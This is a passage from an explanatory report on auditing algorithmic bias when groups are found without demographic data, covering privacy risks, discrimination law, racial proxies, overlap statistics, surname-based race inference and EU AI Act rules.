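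Suppose 3% of a lender's applicants are gay, and the model misclassifies 30% of them and 10% of everyone else. The overall error rate is 10.6%. If the recorded features carry no information about sexual orientation, gay applicants will be spread roughly evenly among the clusters, so each cluster will have an error rate of about 10.6% and none will stand out. A guarantee based on the overall error rate doesn't protect such a small minority either.

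DRO would still give gay applicants somewhat more weight than their share of applicants, since they account for about 8% of the errors. But a model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features, so it can't correct its mistakes about gay applicants without also changing its predictions for other people with similar records.

Now suppose the data includes something that reveals sexual orientation, such as membership of a gay sports club, and one cluster is 80% gay. Its error rate is 26%, so the method finds it easily. But anyone who sees a list of the cluster's members can guess that a person on it is gay and be right four times in five. The information that allows the method to find the group could also expose its members. Tomasev and colleagues describe deliberate campaigns to out gay people, and cite evidence that fairness methods can leak information about who was in the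 training data, especially for disadvantaged groups.

If a group can't be identified from the recorded data, whether its members are left unprotected depends on the harm. A lending model's decisions depend only on recorded features, so it can refuse gay applicants more often than others only if the two groups' records differ. Suppose no rule based on those records could identify gay applicants with more than 55% accuracy, averaged equally over the two groups, where guessing would score 50%. Their approval rates could then differ by at most 10 percentage points, because the lender's decision could itself be used as such a rule.

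A model can have a higher error rate for a group even when the group's records look like everyone else's. For example, a medical model could be wrong far more often about transgender patients whose hormone treatment is missing from the data. Tomasev and colleagues warn that models may not account well for how hormone treatment interacts with other conditions, because most training data comes from people who aren't transgender.

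Their hope is more realistic when the system reacts to something in the data. They cite a study of a toxic-speech detector that routinely rated drag queens' posts just as offensive as white supremacists' posts and associated words such as "gay" and "lesbian" with toxicity. A method could find a cluster of wrongly flagged posts that contain these words without knowing any author's sexual orientation. The found group would consist of posts, and correcting the detector could help the people who write them.

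Collecting labels would allow a direct check, but Partnership on AI's *AI bias is putting LGBTQIA+ people at risk* warns that gathering the data can itself cause harm. So if a method finds no disadvantage for queer people, there may be no safe way to tell whether the system treats them well or the method missed them.

### What a mismatch costs, and what a search can gain

The most serious risk of a mismatch is that a system that harms a protected group will pass an audit. Swisher describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores because it treated past spending as a measure of medical need. An auditor who looked for people whose spending the algorithm predicted badly might have found nothing wrong, since the fault was in the choice of what to predict. If the company then announced that it had found no biased clusters, patients would have a harder time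 persuading anyone to look again.

Missing data can hide a disparity in the same way. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) note in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that most local and state records of COVID-19 patients in the United States frequently omitted race. These omissions largely hid the particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latinx people until the data and the methods for inferring race improved.

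A mismatch can also misdirect repairs. In the DUO case, reviewing only the flagged cluster from 2014 would have left out about 65% of students with a non-European background. Money spent on the cluster's other members would still be useful if the system had treated them badly too. But an organisation with a limited budget may consider the problem solved once the cluster's figures improve.

Members of a found group may also have no shared basis for complaint. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. A US court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, but his claims about the software's unequal effects are pending, and the court has allowed the case to proceed as a collective action. Mobley could describe himself in terms that other applicants and a judge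 would understand. People in a cluster defined by click patterns, by contrast, don't know they belong to it, can't find one another, and have no organisation to represent them. Wachter adds that a company could create mixed groups to hide a disproportionate effect on, say, women.

A search that doesn't start from recognised categories can find harms that those categories hide. Tomasev and colleagues cite a study finding that US employment protections raised gay men's hourly wages by an average of 2.7% but reduced lesbian women's employment by 1.7%. An auditor who compared only gay and straight workers could miss the second effect. Tomasev and colleagues also describe a model for choosing patients who might benefit from drugs that prevent HIV. It identified 46.4% of future cases among men in the validation data and none among women. Sex was known in both studies, so a conventional audit could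 have found these differences, but only if someone had thought to make the comparison. A clustering method might reveal a combination of characteristics that nobody had thought to check.

Finding such a combination gives an organisation a reason to investigate, though it doesn't guarantee legal help, as the Parris case shows. If the same group fares badly in many systems, legislators also have a reason to consider protecting it.

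### How a found group can support an indirect discrimination claim

A found group can be useful in court without closely matching a protected population, because it can help a claimant identify the neutral rule or practice behind indirect discrimination. But only demographic data from outside the method can show that the rule or practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

Suppose a lender refuses everyone in a cluster and approves everyone else:

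| Applicants | Total | In the cluster (refused) | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 135 | 85% |

Only 23% of the people in the cluster (40 of 175) belong to the minority. Yet the minority's approval rate is 0.71 times that of everyone else, below the 0.8 threshold of the US four-fifths rule of thumb.

If the minority were approved at the same rate as everyone else, the cluster would not be evidence of indirect discrimination against them. Swisher explains that US disparate impact law, which covers unequal effects, is also tied to protected classes. The applicants who skip capital letters would therefore have no claim of this kind in either system, however large the gap in error rates.

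### What counts as a racial proxy

When a found group partly overlaps with a racial population, lawyers may ask whether the group, or a feature that defines it, is a proxy for race. Almost every recorded feature has some correlation with race in a society as unequal as the United States, so a legal rule needs a narrower definition than correlation alone. Gamal shows that US judges have not agreed on one:

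- *Ancestry:* Hawaii allowed only descendants of people who lived on the islands in 1778 to vote for the trustees of an agency that manages resources for Indigenous Hawaiians. The Supreme Court held that ancestry was a proxy for race in this case, although the two did not overlap completely.
- *Former slavery:* Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that "freedmen" was "a decidedly under-inclusive proxy for race", because not all Black Americans had been slaves. He treated laws that helped freed slaves as race-neutral.
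- *Neighbourhood and arrests:* an appeals court accepted that both could plausibly be proxies for race in Chicago, but left the question open for pending criminal charges.
- *Hairstyle:* another appeals court rejected a claim by a Black woman who lost a job offer because she refused to cut off her locks. The court reasoned that discrimination law protects traits people can't change, which might include hair texture but not a hairstyle.

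Gamal argues that no formula can resolve these conflicts. Courts and officials once used hair, ancestry and place of residence to decide a person's race, so she regards these features as part of how race was created. She thinks deciding which correlations matter is a moral and political choice that programmers now make with little supervision.

Gamal criticises Meta's 2022 settlement with the US government over housing advertisements. Meta agreed to remove targeting options that directly described protected groups or were "semantically or conceptually related" to them. This restricts what the company can call its groups, but not how its algorithms form them. A cluster labelled "Group 7" could comply even if nearly all its members were Black. Meta also planned a system that would use estimated race to reduce differences between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who see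 it. This addresses outcomes more directly, but Gamal objects that it lets the company and officials decide, without public debate, which differences are acceptable.

Others favour a numerical limit. Fagan (2025) suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on how much proxy power a variable may have as courts learn more. Swisher proposes that a classification should be presumed discriminatory if its mutual information with a protected attribute exceeds a threshold. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

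I(C; A) = Σ p(c, a) · log₂ [p(c, a) / (p(c) · p(a))]

C is whether a person is in the cluster, A is whether the person belongs to the minority, and the sum covers all four combinations. In the lending example, the score is 0.02 bits, about 5% of the 0.47 bits needed to identify the minority completely. A threshold would have to be very low to flag this cluster, even though refusing everyone in it produces a large gap in approval rates. A fixed threshold would also work badly for small minorities, because even a perfect match with a minority of 1% would score only 0.08 bits. The score would therefore need adjusting for the minority's size.

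The dispute also affects attempts to repair a disparity. In *Proxy discrimination necessitates heightened scrutiny*, written for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group that opposes racial preferences, Culver (2025) objects to schools and government bodies using postcode or income as a proxy for race after the Supreme Court's ban on affirmative action in college admissions. Using the same variable can therefore attract complaints both for excluding a racial group and for helping it. Banks et al. (2026) warn that if the Supreme Court reads the constitution as requiring colour-blindness, it may invalidate laws that require or even permit a response to unequal outcomes from AI. A US public agency that gives special help to a found group could face a stronger legal challenge the more closely that group matches a racial one.

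## How correspondence can be tested

How a court or legislature treats a group found without demographic data may depend on how closely that group matches a protected population. The method's output alone can't show how close the match is, because the method would return the same groups if everyone's protected attributes were different.

### Two cities with identical records

Suppose lenders in two invented cities, Northport and Southport, each have 1,000 applicants. Every applicant in Northport has a counterpart in Southport with the same recorded features, the same true outcome and the same decision from the model. Each city has 200 applicants from an ethnic minority, but minority applicants in one city mostly have majority counterparts in the other. Both lenders run the same clustering program with the same seed, the number that fixes its random choices.

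| | Northport | Southport |
|---|---|---|
| People in the flagged cluster | 100 | 100 |
| Error rate in the cluster | 40% | 40% |
| Error rate outside it | 10% | 10% |
| Minority applicants in the cluster | 90 | 20 |
| Error rate for minority applicants | 23.5% | 13% |
| Error rate for everyone else | 10.4% | 13% |

The last two rows assume that ethnicity makes no difference to the error rate within the cluster or outside it. The lenders have only the first three rows, which are the same in both cities. In Northport, the cluster reveals a large ethnic disparity. In Southport, there is no disparity, and the cluster has exactly the number of minority applicants expected in a random group of 100.

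In symbols, the found groups are

G = M(X, Y, Ŷ, s)

where M is the method, X the features, Y the true outcomes, Ŷ the model's predictions and s the seed. The protected attribute, A, does not appear on the right-hand side, so reassigning it leaves G unchanged. More applicants, more features or a better algorithm would not help, because the same reassignment would still be possible.

The reassignment argument shows only that a claim of correspondence needs some knowledge from outside the method, and the auditor then has to ask how good that knowledge is. For example, if a cluster covers six streets that everyone knows to be mostly Somali, an analyst can use that knowledge to reasonably reject most reassignments of its members' ethnicity.

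### When group totals are enough

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved a related result for auditors who have two datasets but can't link individuals between them. One dataset contains decisions and proxies for race, such as surname and postcode. The other, such as a census, contains the same proxies and race. Unless each combination of proxies determines either a person's race or the decision about them, more than one value for the racial disparity will fit both datasets, even with unlimited data.

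Their argument rests on a limit that also applies to clusters. If a people out of n are in a cluster and b belongs to the number in the minority, then

max(0, a + b − n) ≤ overlap ≤ min(a, b)

In a postcode with 100 applicants, of whom 40 are in the flagged cluster and 30 belong to the minority, the overlap could be anything from 0 to 30 people. The limits are much tighter in a highly segregated postcode. If 190 of its 200 applicants belong to the minority and 95 of the 200 are in the cluster, at least 85 people must be in both.

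How useful the range is depends on the proxies. Kallus and colleagues found wide ranges for racial disparities in mortgage lending when they used location and income, but narrow ones for doses of the blood thinner warfarin when they used genetic data. When the range is wide, an auditor has reason not to trust any single estimate. The auditor can get a single answer by assuming that race and outcome are unrelated among people with the same proxy values, but Kallus and colleagues consider this unrealistic when the proxies are only a surname and an address.

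### Measures of overlap

Once an auditor has demographic data, the simplest summary is a table of four counts. The following invented example has a cluster that is almost pure but misses most of the minority:

| | Minority | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cluster | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Outside the cluster | 155 | 795 | 950 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The three measures used for the Dutch clusters follow directly:

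- *Precision* = 45 / 50 = 90%.
- *Recall* = 45 / 200 = 22.5%.
- *Lift* = 90% / 20% = 4.5.

More than three-quarters of the minority are outside the cluster, yet an auditor who reported only precision would conclude that the method had found them. Average purity in the medical studies essentially measures precision. Recall alone can also mislead because it ignores non-members in the cluster. A cluster containing all 1,000 people would have a recall of 100%, but its lift would be 1, the value expected by chance.

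The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares two complete ways of dividing the same people. It considers every pair of people and counts those whom both divisions put together:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that are together in both divisions. M is the average of two counts, the number of pairs together in the first division and the number together in the second. E is the number of pairs expected to be together in both by chance, which is the product of those two counts divided by the number of all possible pairs. The index is 1 for identical divisions and averages 0 for random ones.

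The example has 499,500 possible pairs. The division into "in the cluster" and "outside" keeps 452,000 together, and the division by ethnicity keeps 339,500 together. S is 328,550, E is about 307,215 and M is 395,750, which gives an ARI of 0.24. The adjustment for chance matters because the two divisions agree on 73% of pairs, but chance alone would give about 65%.

The ARI measures agreement across the whole division, so it can be low even when one cluster matches a population perfectly. Suppose a method puts all 200 minority applicants in their own cluster and splits everyone else into four clusters of 200. Precision and recall for the minority are both 100%, yet the ARI is only 0.21, lower than for the cluster that missed most of them. The ARI is therefore better for comparing whole sets of clusters than for checking whether one cluster matches one population.

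### Overlap by chance

A permutation test shows how much overlap chance would produce. The auditor keeps the clusters fixed, shuffles the minority labels among the 1,000 people, counts how many land in the cluster, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with at least the real overlap) / (1 + number of shuffles)

In the example, shuffling puts 10 minority members in the cluster on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. An overlap of 45 would almost certainly never occur, so p would be about 0.0001. An overlap of 14 or more would occur in roughly one shuffle in ten, so observing 14 would be weak evidence of correspondence.

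If an auditor has compared several clusters with several protected groups, they must repeat the search on each shuffled dataset. For a fair test, they then compare the best match in the real data with the best match in each shuffled dataset.

As in the Dutch audit, statistical significance is a poor guide to correspondence in a large dataset. If a minority made up 20% of 100,000 applicants, a cluster of 5,000 that was 22% minority would easily pass a significance test, even though its lift would be only 1.1.

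An auditor can test a rival explanation for the overlap, such as income, by shuffling the labels only among people with similar incomes. If the real overlap is then no longer unusual, it still exists, but it may be there only because the cluster and the minority both have low incomes.

### Demographic evidence and its errors

What people say about themselves is usually the best evidence. Andrus and Villeneuve observe that self-reported labels are likely to be the most accurate, but that many people won't supply them without a reason to support the project. When other people assign the labels, the data are more complete but less accurate, and some characteristics, such as sexuality, may be impossible to determine from a photograph. Observers' labels are still useful for studying how people react to someone's apparent race.

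A small labelled sample can be enough to estimate precision, but recall is harder to estimate. In the example, the auditor could ask all 50 people in the cluster about their ethnicity, plus a random 100 of the 950 outside it. If everyone answered, the auditor would know the precision exactly. About 16 of the 100 people sampled outside the cluster would belong to the minority. Given sampling error, the true number among all 950 could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 220, so the estimate of recall would range from 17% to 33%. If minority members were less willing to answer than others, both measures could be wrong by more than the sampling error suggests.

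A separate survey can help when an organisation can't ask its own customers about their ethnicity. The survey must record ethnicity and the features used for clustering, so that the auditor can assign each respondent to a cluster. Its main weakness is that respondents may differ from the people who use the system. A survey of a city's residents, for example, includes many who would never apply to a particular lender.

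Auditors can use official group totals to test correspondence without identifying anyone. The totals worked well in the Dutch student grant audit because all students with the same education, age and distance from home were in the same cluster. If the clusters had also depended on, say, students' bank balances, the totals would have given only a range for each cluster's demographic makeup.

Official tables can also omit small populations. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* describes a rule that withholds results for groups of fewer than ten people. Under that rule, the tables could leave out a minority of 180 students entirely if they were spread over 20 combinations, with nine students in each.

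### Inference from surname and address

When none of these sources is available, American auditors often turn to Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the method LinkedIn uses. It has had legal consequences: Kallus and colleagues recount that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it to support an analysis that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. BISG combines two probabilities:

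P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. Four in every 100,000 white Americans live in a certain wealthy district, as does one in every 100,000 Black Americans. The formula gives anyone with that surname in that district a 20% probability of being Black. If the auditor assigns everyone to their most likely category, the auditor will classify every Black resident with that surname as white.

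Such errors can vary with the income of an area. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) divided North Carolina voters into 20 bands by the median income of their area. BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the lowest band and over 65% in the highest. If one cluster contained 100 Black people from the lowest band and another contained 100 from the highest, an auditor using BISG would count about 60 of them in the first cluster and fewer than 35 in the second. The auditor could mistake this difference, which comes entirely from labelling errors, for a real difference between the clusters.

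Part of this problem may be fixable. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) examined voters whose surnames are missing from the census list, for whom standard BISG uses a generic estimate. Replacing that estimate with a prediction based on the name greatly weakened the link between error and income. Other errors come from BISG's assumption that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) points out that when a woman takes the surname of a husband of another race, her name reflects his race instead of hers. These errors may not cancel out if such women also differ from others in the outcome being studied.

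The errors can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. Inferred race overstated gaps in mortgage lending, but *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that BISG shrank racial gaps in voting frequency and party registration towards zero, while the standard correction, BIRDiE, overshot. *STRATA* (2025) reports an overall error rate of 15.1% for BISG on Florida voters, but also cites a study of small-business lending in which such errors distorted the measured approval gap by up to 43%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well the labels will work in an audit.

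If the clustering used postcode and race was inferred partly from address, the clusters will match the inferred racial groups partly because both depend on location. An auditor would do better to compare the clusters with labels that don't rely on any of the clustering features. *ℓBISG* (2026) explains that BISG is also hard to use in most countries because it needs a table of surnames by race. The paper's method replaces this table with lists of names typical of each group, but still needs data on where the groups live.

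### What EU law now allows

European organisations have had more legal scope to check a cluster against ethnicity since July 2026. The EU's AI Act previously let developers and suppliers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers, suppliers and users of other AI systems and models. It entered into force on 27 July, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

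The new Article 4a calls this processing exceptional and requires it to be strictly necessary. For systems that are not high-risk, and for organisations that use high-risk ones, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. All of the following conditions apply, in addition to the GDPR:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
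- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

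An organisation could use the reassignment argument to help meet the first and last conditions, since it shows why clustering without ethnicity can't answer a question about ethnicity. However, processing individual records would be harder to justify if anonymous official totals could answer the question, as they did for the Dutch clusters. The ban on access by other parties may also make it difficult to involve an outside auditor, and deleting the data could prevent the organisation from repeating the same comparison a year later.

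The law doesn't require these additional organisations to look for bias, so a lender could continue to use only clustering and never find out who is in the clusters. The digital rights group EDRi raises the opposite concern in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), arguing that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data.

### What an incomplete audit should disclose

Even with some demographic data, an audit can be hard to interpret. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used US census survey data to choose between ordinary training and four fairness methods, hiding race and sex labels for different shares of people. Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons. The recommendation changed more often, in 53.8% of comparisons, when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different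 seed. The new seed also changed which records were in the sample, so the higher figure reflects more than randomness in the algorithms.

Tomar proposes nine disclosures, which fall into three sets:

- *What the audit compared:* all the candidate methods, the rule for choosing between them, and any candidates that make identical predictions.
- *How to judge the result:* how much it changes with a different seed and complete labels, how many people have known attributes, and whether labels are missing at random or more often in some groups.
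- *Who bears the cost:* gaps between combinations such as race and sex, accuracy for the worst-served group beside overall accuracy, and which group is worst served and how often this changes.

New York City already requires published audits of automated hiring tools to report results for combinations of sex and race, along with the number of people whose category is unknown. Its rules let auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, which could exclude a small minority.

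The last disclosure is especially relevant to groups found without demographic data. Tomar looked at cases where one fairness method narrowed a gap by race or sex but harmed a group defined by both. In 73.4% of these cases, the worst-served group differed from the one under ordinary training. But it also differed in 58.4% of comparisons between ordinary models trained with different random seeds. Even when an auditor knows everyone's race and sex, the worst-served group may change when the model is retrained.

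### Does the group stay the same?

An auditor can check whether a found group is stable without any demographic data. The simplest check is to run the method several times with different random seeds and compare the results, either with the adjusted Rand index (ARI) or by counting how many members the flagged clusters share.

Stability can't establish a match, since both lenders in the invented cities would get equally stable clusters. Instability can limit one, however. If A and B are flagged clusters from two runs and M is any population, then

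|A ∩ M| + |B ∩ M| ≤ |M| + |A ∩ B|

where the bars mean "number of people in" and ∩ means "in both". Suppose each cluster has 200 members but only 50 people are in both. For any minority of 200, the two overlaps add up to at most 250, so recall averages at most 62.5%. No minority of that size could match both clusters well, whoever its members were.

The auditor can also test the choice of features by leaving out one at a time and checking whether the cluster remains. If it disappears without postcode, the group probably reflects where people live. If it disappears without a trivial feature, such as the device someone used to apply, it is a weak basis for a claim about a population. In a study of chest X-rays, for example, the cluster associated with Pacific Islander patients did not reappear when the researchers used a different image model.

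The number of clusters and their minimum size need the same treatment. An auditor who tries several settings should report precision, recall and lift for each, because choosing the setting with the best match is another form of searching. Fixing the setting before obtaining the demographic data is safer.

Because the people in the data change from year to year, researchers can compare years in two ways. They can rerun the method on the new people to see whether a similar group emerges, or assign the new people to the old clusters to see whether the old description still fits. The Dutch audit reran the method and found that the direction of the disparity was stable, but the group identified was not.

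### What people read into a cluster

Someone must also describe the group in words, and a plausible description can be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people describe clusters of images, called slices. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and produced 60 slices for five kinds of object. Two slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, supplied 20 slices each. The other 20 were random samples of the model's mistakes, used as a baseline.

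Fifteen computing students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw 20 images and wrote down what kind of image they thought the model did badly on. Three students described each slice, giving 180 descriptions.

The researchers then searched for other images that fitted each description. They found enough images to test 136 descriptions, and counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of that object generally.

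| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only Domino was significantly better than the baseline. Participants said slices from both Domino and PlaneSpot were easier to describe than random mistakes, and their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images, compared with about 9 for the baseline. But descriptions that fitted at least 15 images were no more likely to be correct than descriptions of these slices overall, with 60% correct compared with 61%.

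People also disagreed. The three people who described each slice gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from the two methods, as when they all wrote that the model did badly on broccoli on pizza. They gave three different descriptions for 30% of the slices.

The participants wrongly assumed that the model did badly on everything that fitted their description. Slice discovery methods look for errors, so a slice may contain only the failures from a group on which the model usually succeeds. The same could happen with people. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 10 of 100 recent immigrants and 90 of 900 other applicants, an error rate of 10% for both. A method that clusters by errors might put all 10 wrongly refused immigrants in a slice with two other wrongly refused applicants. Immigrants would make up 83% of the slice, and every decision in it would be wrong, even though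 the model's error rate is no higher for immigrants than for other applicants.

Johnson and colleagues tested only students, using photographs of objects, so their percentages may not apply to auditors describing groups of people. Auditors can still use their method of checking. For example, an auditor who thinks a cluster consists of recent immigrants can measure the error rate for a new sample of recent immigrants, including those outside the cluster.

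### From overlap to history

As with the twelve loan applicants, even a perfect match would not show that historical disadvantage caused the gap. Suppose a lender's flagged cluster contains every applicant from a minority whose names often have accents, and nobody else. Every measure of overlap would be the same whether the cause was generations of exclusion or a software update that misreads accented letters.

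Records of exclusion, such as old lending policies and maps showing where institutions refused to do business, are the most direct evidence about the past, as long as the auditor can connect today's applicants with the people in them. A column of race labels doesn't record the generations of oppression and disenfranchisement that Andrus and Villeneuve consider part of being Black in the United States, beyond having dark skin.

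Similar gaps in other institutions make a local accident less likely. If the minority also fares badly with landlords, employers and other lenders, the software update can't be the whole explanation. This evidence is weaker if the gaps share a cause, for example because all the lenders bought the same model or rely on the same credit records.

An auditor can best link past and present by tracing a path from past treatment to the feature that affects the model. Bogen notes that US postcodes correlate with race partly because of redlining, the practice of denying loans and other services to residents of particular neighbourhoods. To complete the path from redlining to a lender's cluster, an auditor might show that lenders redlined the district, that fewer families there could buy homes, that their descendants have shorter credit records, and that the model makes more mistakes when records are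 short. Each step needs its own evidence. The auditor should also look at similar districts that lenders did not redline. If residents there have equally short records and the model is wrong about them equally often, redlining may not explain the gap.

Sometimes we can trace only part of the path that leads to a disadvantage. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a British university admissions algorithm that combined students' predicted performance with the quality of their schools, which disadvantaged applicants from poorer or less established schools. It is clear how an applicant's school affected their score, but we can't tell from the algorithm's data why those schools were poorer.

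Testimony from the people affected can reveal causes that nobody recorded. An applicant might explain that branch staff discouraged her parents from applying, which would not appear in a file of completed applications. Bogen recommends qualitative research with people who use a system or are subject to it, and lasting relationships with communities so that they can help define fairness. However, people rarely know how an institution treated others, and those who come forward may not be typical. In the Dutch case, the files of students' lawyers first suggested a pattern, and official figures then confirmed it.

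### The least evidence for each claim

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The system serves the found group worse | A gap on a stated bias metric among people whose data did not help form the group, with a correction for the number of groups tested |
| The found group is stable | Mostly the same members with different seeds, features and numbers of clusters; for a claim about several years, a similar group in each |
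| A description of the group is right | A similar gap in a fresh sample of everyone who fits the description |
| The group overlaps with a population | Demographic data from outside the method, and more overlap than in shuffled data after repeating any search |
| The group can stand in for the population | High precision and high recall, on a stated definition of the population, in new data |
| The system serves a protected population worse | A direct comparison between that population and others on the bias metric, whether or not any cluster matches it |
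| The population is historically marginalised | Records of its exclusion or subordination, and a reason to connect its present members with those records |
| The gap results from that history | A traced path from past treatment to the features or labels behind the gap, and a test of the main rival explanations |
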